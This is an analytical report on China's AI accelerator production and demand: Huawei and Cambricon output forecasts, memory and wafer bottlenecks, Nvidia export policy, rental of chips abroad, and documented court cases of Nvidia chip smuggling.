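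Chipmakers other than Huawei add more to the unit count than to the computing power. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including 300,000 of its top models. If those 300,000 were all Siyuan 590s, they would have the computing power of about 76,000 H100s, or 9 percent of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei. The stronger Siyuan 690 was still in testing when TrendForce warned that large-scale production might slip to the second half of the year.

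DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts 2.12 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese companies in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. That implies 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out many weaker chips. In computing power, China's total for 2026 is probably between 1.1 and 1.5 million H100e, if Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is right and Huawei supplies 60 to 80 percent of the total.

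### Memory or wafers?

Patel and colleagues make the strongest case that memory is the limit. They calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000, because SMIC could make far more logic dies than the available memory could supply. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the limit, but notes that its projections are upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run short first.

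Futurum's *Escape Velocity* reaches the same conclusion on weaker grounds. It compares a 13.9-fold rise in Huawei's silicon output over nine quarters with a 20.6-fold rise in CXMT's output over eleven, and calls the result unambiguous. But these increases work out to nearly the same quarterly growth, 34 and 32 percent. Growth rates also can't show which input is scarcer without each company's starting output.

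Others, such as Liang and Li, point to SMIC's factories. *中国AI芯片大报告*, by the investment research firm Bernstein, identifies foundry and advanced packaging capacity as the probable bottlenecks in 2025. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes access to advanced logic, HBM and packaging as severely constrained but does not rank them.

Much of this dispute is over how many wafers SMIC can process. The following figures use the yields from the section on wafer capacity: 50 good dies per wafer for the 950, 14 for the 910C and about 320 for a phone processor.

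| Use in 2026 | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 4,500 |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | up to 6,400 |
| 30 million phone processors, as an example | 7,800 |
| Cambricon, on JP Morgan's forecast | 2,300 |
| Total | up to 21,000 |

The 910C figure would be lower if some of the dies came from TSMC. If China was processing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, as Nikkei's sources said in early 2026, these uses alone could fill its factories. But if SMIC has capacity for 60,000 wafers a month, as SemiAnalysis estimates, almost two thirds of that capacity would be left.

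What limits production also depends on the chip. Memory looks like the tighter limit for the 910C and 950DT. The 950PR doesn't need scarce HBM, so its output probably depends on wafers or packaging. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's capacity determines how many 950PR orders Huawei can fill, and that 750,000 chips would be too few to meet demand. Cambricon and the smaller companies get wafers only after Huawei, so they may run short of logic dies even while Huawei has some to spare.

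Inventories would show whether memory or logic limits production. Huawei should have good logic dies waiting for HBM if memory is the limit, and unused HBM if logic is. Neither Huawei nor CXMT publishes those figures, but 2027 shipments of the 950DT should provide a test. If they rise in step with CXMT's HBM yield, without Huawei getting more wafers from SMIC, memory was the limit. If they don't, or if Huawei has to make fewer phone chips in order to make more 950DTs, the limit was logic or packaging.

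Judging by current prices, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer than advanced wafers. Chinese buyers have paid several times the normal price for smuggled HBM, while SMIC's average revenue per wafer rose only about 11 percent in a year. But officials help decide who gets advanced wafers, so SMIC's prices may not reflect how scarce those wafers are.

### Projections to 2030

With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The gap is the product of two others:

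gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which makes its output nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times in 2028, but by then Nvidia would have 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times as large. Extra memory alone wouldn't close the gap, since even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would rise to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

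These projections leave out accelerators without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's 2026 units. The 950PR's successor, the 960PR, will do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so making 2 million of them in 2028 would triple Epoch AI's figure for that year, to about 3 percent of Nvidia's output. If each 960PR needs four dies the size of the 950's, making 2 million in a year would take about 17,000 wafers a month, nearly as many advanced wafers as China was making in early 2026, according to Nikkei's sources.

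Epoch AI's most optimistic projection, for 2030, assumes that Chinese memory makers can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

That calculation assumed that Huawei would make only the Ascend 980, whose specifications weren't yet public. Huawei has since announced an 8-bit rate of 7.2 PFLOPS, about 10 percent lower than Epoch AI's assumption implies, which would cut the result to 11 to 16 million. The supply of logic dies could reduce it further. The 980 is meant to be 7.2 times as fast as the 950, so even on SMIC's projected N+5 process it might need about ten dies of the 950's size. The 3 to 4.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's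 scenario would then take 50,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the yield assumed here, before any packaging losses. To make that many, China would need to greatly expand production at both SMIC and CXMT.

McGuire's scenarios for the Council on Foreign Relations start from the number of chips made instead of the memory available. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 accelerators in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His high case doubles each figure. Even in the high case, the computing power Huawei produces falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia makes more chips each year and each one is more powerful. McGuire assumed that Huawei would still be making only 950s in 2027. The 960DT, which Huawei now plans to launch in the first quarter, has twice the computing power. If Huawei could make 4 million of those instead,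 it would produce about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2027, but each chip would need twice as much HBM.

### The more favourable forecasts

Investment banks and brokers tend to be more optimistic, partly because they compare Chinese supply with Chinese demand rather than with Nvidia's output. Bernstein first predicted that domestic companies' share of China's AI chip market would grow from 17 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2027, assuming that 7 nm production would expand quickly. It later forecast, according to Aigazine, that domestic supply would rise from $16 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, slightly more than that year's projected demand of $88 billion.

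These figures are in dollars, which makes them hard to compare with computing power. When Huawei raises the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, the value of its supply rises even if it makes no more chips. Bernstein's forecast also depends on supply more than doubling in 2028, while demand grows by about a quarter. Chinese companies may want much more computing power than they can currently buy. If so, many would still not have enough even if supply and demand balanced at $88 billion.

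Morgan Stanley has been almost as optimistic. According to Index.vn, the bank forecast that China would supply about 76 percent of its own AI GPUs by 2030, assuming that advanced capacity would grow to 20,000 wafers a month by 2027, 42,000 by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, and that yields would improve to around 50 percent. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* gives another Morgan Stanley forecast, that China would supply 86 percent of a $67 billion market.

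Memory matters less in Morgan Stanley's forecasts because the bank expects many Chinese accelerators not to use HBM. Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 and 2027 because designers were turning to phone-type memory and 6 or 7 nm processes for chips that run models. In the bank's December 2026 forecast, Chinese HBM3E would be enough for less than a fifth of the accelerators China ships in 2027, which implies total shipments of more than 4 million. JP Morgan expects domestic shipments to grow from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million in 2028, according to ProPakistani. These forecasts are compatible with Epoch AI's projections if most of the chips have slower memory, but those chips would be less useful for training models and generating long answers.

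Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects China's supply of wafers at 7 nm and below to grow by 46 percent a year through 2035. At that rate, supply would double in less than two years and grow 30-fold in nine. To achieve this, China would need far more scanners than its own toolmakers can supply today.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

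| Forecast | Prediction | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | IDC: 812,000 from Huawei alone |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | IDC: 812,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | Epoch AI: 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs in 2026 | Epoch AI: 430,000 |
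| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 42,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 | Nikkei: under 20,000 early in the year |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | Chinese chips take 50% of China's market in 2026 | TrendForce, June 2026: 79% |

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 looks badly wrong on total output, though most of the later figures are themselves estimates and those for 2026 could still change. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall by more than half, while Epoch AI thinks it nearly doubled. The forecast was about right on Chinese HBM, but it didn't account for the 750,000 950PRs that don't use it or the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei could still make with foreign memory.

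McGuire's scenarios for 2025 were similarly too cautious. He called 800,000 Ascends a "very aggressive" assumption, but that figure now looks like the best estimate. His main conclusion still held, because Nvidia's lead was so large that doubling Huawei's output made little difference.

Morgan Stanley's wafer forecasts have moved both up and down. One put SMIC at no more than 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027. In *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips*, the bank predicted that capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 22,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 42,000 in 2026. In the forecast reported by Index.vn, capacity does not reach a similar level until 2028. The three forecasts may not cover exactly the same wafers, but the two-year difference is a reason to be cautious about the bank's figures for 2030.

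Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market has risen faster than forecasters expected, but market share is a poor measure of production. It can rise because foreign companies sell less, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) predicted a domestic share of 50 percent just after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. By June 2026, TrendForce was forecasting a share of only 21 percent for foreign companies. Analysts also disagree about the domestic share in 2025, which IDC put at 41 percent and TrendForce at 66 percent.

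## How much computing power China wants and where else it gets it

Nobody can count how many accelerators Chinese companies want. Analysts can estimate supply from wafers, memory stacks and shipments, but demand depends on prices, budgets and which chips the US and Chinese governments allow. A company that would buy 100,000 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each might want only 20,000 Ascends at $32,000, because they are weaker and its engineers would have to rewrite software for them. If it can get neither, it may cut its budget, and the unmet demand will not appear in its accounts.

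### Counting workloads

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates demand by adding up the work Chinese AI systems do. It estimates that running chatbots, business services, video generators, recommendation systems and surveillance takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working around the clock. Servers are partly idle at night and between requests, so at 55 percent utilisation this work would need 431,000. Training adds 128,000, an estimate that starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. The total is about 558,000 H100e.

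ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 percent of China's AI chips are working at any moment, and estimates a fleet of 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. This seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 figure already includes them. Only about 271,000 H100e would be working at any moment, which at 20 percent implies a fleet of 1.4 million. It would also be odd for companies that are short of chips to leave four fifths of them unused. A companion ChinaTalk article with the same title counts chips made, bought, smuggled and rented, and also gets 2.8 million, but this agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it looks.

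About 602 million people in China had used generative AI by December 2025, but most of them need very little computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). They would need nearly 16,000 H100e at the rate ChinaTalk uses for business customers, 800,000 tokens an hour per H100, but that is still only 7 percent of the computing power used to serve models. Businesses that build AI into their own software are the largest group, at 50,000 H100e, or about 40 percent of the estimated American level.

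China's demand for computing power could rise quickly if its businesses start to use AI as heavily as American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that token use worldwide is growing about fivefold a year. If China's use grew that fast and each chip produced no more tokens than before, after a year China would need 1.7 million more H100e to serve models. That is more than its entire 2026 output of accelerators, which is probably 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e. Better software would reduce the need, perhaps by a lot.

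### Signs of a shortage

Prices are the clearest evidence that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the Ascend 950PR rose by about 20 percent after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, which supported Huawei's chips from launch. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had all placed orders with Huawei. Higher memory prices explain some of the increases across the industry, but Huawei would have struggled to pass on that cost if its customers had had better alternatives.

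Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough Ascend chips. In November, SMIC's Zhao Haijun said that demand for computing power was outstripping supply. According to Ma, Zhao thought the supply of memory chips might roughly match demand after mid-2028 while computing chips remained scarce. Zhao was describing the industry in general. Huawei and SMIC both benefit when customers expect a shortage and order early.

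Buyers also report a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly called it its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* draws a similar conclusion from a tour of Chinese developers and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as China's entire AI industry. Lim (2024) had already described companies limiting access for lack of chips, in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*.

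### What the budgets would buy

American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones. The International Energy Agency, cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), put the capital spending of five large technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by another 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion. In February 2025, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, including 85 billion yuan on AI processors.

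McGuire's ratio of seven to one implies that the Chinese cloud companies spent roughly $57 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs, which McGuire also cites, expected spending by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to stay nearly flat and the ratio to reach nine to one by 2027. Spending in 2026 could therefore reasonably range from $57 billion, if it doesn't grow, to $100 billion, if it grows as fast as American spending. If half goes to accelerators, roughly the proportion in ByteDance's plan, the companies would have $29 to $50 billion for them.

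How much computing power that money buys depends on the chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices a CloudMatrix 384 at about $8 million, or $20,800 per Ascend 910C. The other prices below are Epoch AI's guesses, with Huawei's 60 percent increase added for the 950DT.

| If all the money went on | Price per accelerator | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, in CloudMatrix systems | $20,800 | 1.4–2.4 million | 1.1–1.9 million |
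| Ascend 950DT | $32,000 | 0.9–1.6 million | 0.5–0.8 million |
| Nvidia B300, if both governments allowed it | $40,000 | 0.7–1.3 million | 1.6–2.8 million |

The CloudMatrix price includes servers and networking and the others don't, so the last two rows are somewhat too high. At CloudMatrix prices, the budgets would pay for roughly what China makes in a year, or somewhat more. The companies set these budgets knowing how few chips they could get, so the comparison doesn't show that supply meets demand. The calculation also leaves out other buyers, such as state-owned telecoms companies and DeepSeek, and includes some money for data centres abroad.

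The same companies also ordered Nvidia's H200, a better chip, when it seemed to be available. Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million by January 2026, according to IFP, the think tank that supports tighter tool controls. An H200 counts as one H100e, so these orders alone exceeded China's probable output for the year. Some buyers may have ordered more than they needed because they expected to receive only part of their order.

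### Nvidia's legal sales, from the H20 to zero

Chinese companies could legally buy fairly powerful Nvidia chips until October 2023, when the US tightened its export limits. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 435,000 of these chips, with the combined computing power of 217,000 H100s. They are A100s, A800s and H800s, the last two made for China with slower links between chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the tighter limits and sold about 1.5 million of them before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025.

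The H20s add only 224,000 H100e because their arithmetic is slow, but each can read 4 terabytes a second from memory, more than an H100. The 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. They may still be among the most useful accelerators in China for generating text.

Washington began allowing H20 sales again that summer, but China's government discouraged companies from buying the chip. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over the H20's alleged security risks. The government also barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* in Tom's Hardware.

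Trump approved the H200 for sale to China in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported after April 2026 that Nvidia had still not delivered any. Chinese buyers could not satisfy both governments, because American rules required them to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. US licences also reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips, so filling orders for two million would have taken at least 27 customers.

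Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the company's share in China had "dropped to zero". TrendForce forecasts a 21 percent share for all foreign suppliers in 2026. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless TrendForce counts chips that Huang left out, such as other companies' products or servers built from existing stock.

Nvidia stopped selling the H200 in China on 17 November 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then acting chief executive, on the decision and reports that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries. This suggests that a few chips had got through, though the number is unclear. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103%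 YoY* (2026). Nvidia could afford to lose these sales because its data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year without China.

Huang had resigned earlier in November and returned before the end of the month. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes him as still firmly in favour of selling to China, so Nvidia may try again if both governments allow it.

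### Why Beijing turned the chips away

McGuire thinks the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chips would have helped, so if the government understood this, it must have been holding out for better ones. Within months Washington offered the much stronger H200, which fits his explanation. But Beijing turned most of those away too. It could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but that would have meant giving up more computing power than China could make in a year, with no guarantee of getting them.

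Industrial policy explains both refusals. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. Every company that has to buy Ascends gives Huawei revenue, and its engineers find faults in CANN. The order to keep Nvidia hardware abroad fits this account especially well, because Chinese developers could still train on the best American chips in other countries while Huawei had the home market largely to itself.

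There is little sign that Beijing refused because it thought Chinese chips were already good enough. Ma quotes an analyst who calls the shift to domestic chips unstoppable whatever Washington does, but Ma writes for the state-owned Global Times, and the companies that ordered two million H200s evidently didn't think domestic chips were good enough yet.

Beijing's refusal to allow imports of American chips did little harm as long as Chinese companies could rent them remotely. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, gives easy remote access as one reason Beijing felt less dependent on physical American chips. If renting becomes difficult and Beijing still refuses imports to protect Huawei's market, the policy will limit Chinese companies' access to computing power much more.

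### Renting chips abroad

Most of the known rented chips are in Southeast Asia and Japan. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. That is about twice the price of a comparable chip, though the fee also covers the servers, building and electricity. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's view, the largest and most uncertain of these rentals is a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

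*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the total between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of the deals journalists have reported, and the upper is roughly everything cloud companies could rent out after supplying the leading American AI developers. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower one. ChinaTalk's simulation, which allows for undiscovered deals, gives a median of 1.03 million, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million.

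Either figure for rented computing power is large compared with what China owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese customers owned 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, is 1.8 million. Renting therefore added between 40 and 100 percent to the computing power China already had.

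Until November 2026 all of this was legal, even when the chips were in the United States, because the export rules covered shipping a chip but not using one over the internet. One reason Tan describes for leaving this gap open is that American intelligence agencies might learn something from Chinese companies' use of American clouds. Another is that Washington could keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve, though it could carry out the threat only once.

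Washington carried out the threat on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China.
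- The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked data centres.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for American-owned companies.

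Twelve million is a low threshold. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so about 760 H100s or 330 B200s would reach it. INF Tech's modest cluster scores about seven times the threshold.

Jefferies, an investment bank, estimates that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the next year. At $40,000 per chip, that would be 1.1 to 1.6 million B300s, or 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e. The estimate probably includes networking equipment and sales to customers with no link to China, but even half of it would roughly match China's total AI chip production in 2026. It is one of the few indications of how much computing power Chinese companies want when they can get Nvidia's best chips.

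The effects are already visible in Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), a Business Times report, says the government is preparing to warn data centre operators. It also cites a New York Times finding that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor on Alibaba's behalf.

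Such cases show why the rule may be hard to enforce. The Carnegie article, written six months earlier, warned that customers could hide behind shell companies or spread a training run over several data centres, and that the bureau already struggled to police physical shipments. It also warned that closing only the foreign route would push Chinese companies towards data centres in the United States, because a chip sold to an American company at home is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to cover both routes, had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026.

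### Why Chinese models are only months behind

China's AI models are not far behind the best American ones, despite the country's shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese. Critics of the export controls see this as the strongest evidence that the hardware gap matters less than chip counts suggest.

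A seven-month lag is compatible with a fairly large gap in computing power, however. At McGuire's growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, the leading training runs of seven months ago used 2.3 times less computing power than today's. If better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, and Chinese developers learn those methods quickly, they could stay seven months behind with about a quarter of the computing power the leader uses in its largest run.

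China's total computing power is far below a quarter of America's, but a single developer doesn't need all of it. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 100,000 H100s could provide in little more than a day. A run 18 times as large, in line with two years' growth at McGuire's rate, would take the same chips about three weeks. Experiments and failed runs need much more computing power, but a few Chinese developers could each have a cluster of that size if they left less for everyone else.

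Chinese developers have also designed their models to need less computing power to run. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Developers can also reduce the computing power needed for training by using stronger models' answers as examples, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models.

Chinese developers have also trained their models on Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes developers training on mixtures of A100s, H100s, H800s and H20s, which is inefficient but evidently works. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which are banned from export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it quotes, says the training may have taken place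 in data centres abroad, where it would have been legal at the time.

ChinaTalk doubts that chips rented abroad are much use for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between countries. This objection seems weak, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. The developer only has to send the training data there and bring the finished model back. Chinese restrictions on exporting users' data are probably a bigger problem.

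Chinese chips play a larger role in running finished models than in training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are beginning to be used in training. The shortage is likely to show up first in slower services, usage limits and fewer experiments, and is hardly visible in a comparison of each country's best model.

The short lag is therefore better evidence of what Chinese developers can do with Nvidia's chips than of what they can do with Huawei's. On the estimates used earlier, Huawei's annual output rose 55 percent, from about 570,000 H100e in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026. If a Chinese developer had to rely on domestic chips and its largest training runs grew only 55 percent a year, while American runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year and methods improved as assumed above, its lag would lengthen by about five months every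 year. The developer could delay this for a while by using a larger share of its chips for training.

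## How Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China: the known cases

Some of the Nvidia chips in China got there illegally. Most of the public evidence comes from US indictments and from reporters who talked to sellers in China. The indictments are allegations by prosecutors, and several of the cases have not yet gone to trial.

Court records describe roughly the same sequence in each case. A company that looks like a legitimate buyer orders the chips and names a permitted user. The chips go to a transit country, usually in Southeast Asia, where a broker arranges shipment to China. A reseller there then passes them to the company that will use them, unless that company commissioned the operation itself. Most of the chips travel inside complete servers, typically eight to a machine, so the larger cases involve warehouses and freight companies.

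| Case | Hardware | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | plea deal by one company |
| Tampa, Florida | 400 A100s shipped; two other attempts stopped | prosecutors were seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s in May 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | orders for 1,250 servers, all unsuccessful | three people charged in March 2026 |
| Super Micro | about $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them sent to China | one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
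| EarthMade Computer, California | more than $300 million of servers | owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers sent to China | nine people indicted in August 2026 |

### The smaller cases

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, saying that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Wire China notes that Trump approved H200 sales to China the same day, which overshadowed the case. Prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with the nonexistent brand "SANDKYAN", according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The figure of 1,776 H100s is firmer than most in this field because a Houston company, Hao Global, agreed to it in a plea deal, as cited in Epoch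 AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In the Tampa case, prosecutors say that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a fake property company as a front. EconoTimes reports that the company had never completed a property deal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 400 A100s went to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s.

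Sellers' own checks seem to have stopped one alleged smuggling scheme. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. Gerut reports that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The order failed because of a company's compliance controls, as did an attempt to buy another 500 servers. In messages from the court record, Zheng told Kelly to delete every reference to China from a sales pitch because it would draw the government's attention. The messages are evidence of the men's intent, but the case does not add to the number of chips known to have reached China.

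The EarthMade case is much larger. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, whom the FBI accuses of selling GPU servers to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents about who would use them. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, with about 8,500 GPUs if each held eight.

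Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of the 130 Nvidia B300 servers in their case entered China. At eight chips per server, that is 592 B300s, which would have the computing power of about 1,350 H100s. The 400 older A100s in the Tampa case are equivalent to only about 126 H100s.

### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The three allegedly arranged for a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped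 them through Taiwan to Company-1, and that a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on these servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe all of them as smuggled. The Department of Justice has given a figure for only part of the total, saying that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total smuggled is probably much higher. In a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, prosecutors say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were smuggled. It estimates that the full $2.5 billion would correspond to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s.

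The $510 million in shipments made up a fifth of Company-1's purchases over two years and took place within about three weeks, just after the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China. Demand for smuggled chips had therefore probably jumped.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026, while The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) puts the plea in October. He must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and is under home detention in New York until his sentencing, due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account of the scheme, but a court still has to decide what Liaw did and knew.

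Super Micro is not a defendant. The company blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. Both figures come from a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, which estimates that the missing 50,000 had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Some could have been in storage or in transit, or the two counts could refer to different dates.

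Prosecutors first linked Megaspeed to smuggling in a new version of the Super Micro indictment, unsealed on 8 December 2026. It adds a fourth person to the case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, who is also a fugitive, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. One of the companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

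Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw still asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. This account comes from Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of court documents and agency reports. It doesn't say whether the order, which would have supplied about 8,000 GPUs, went through.

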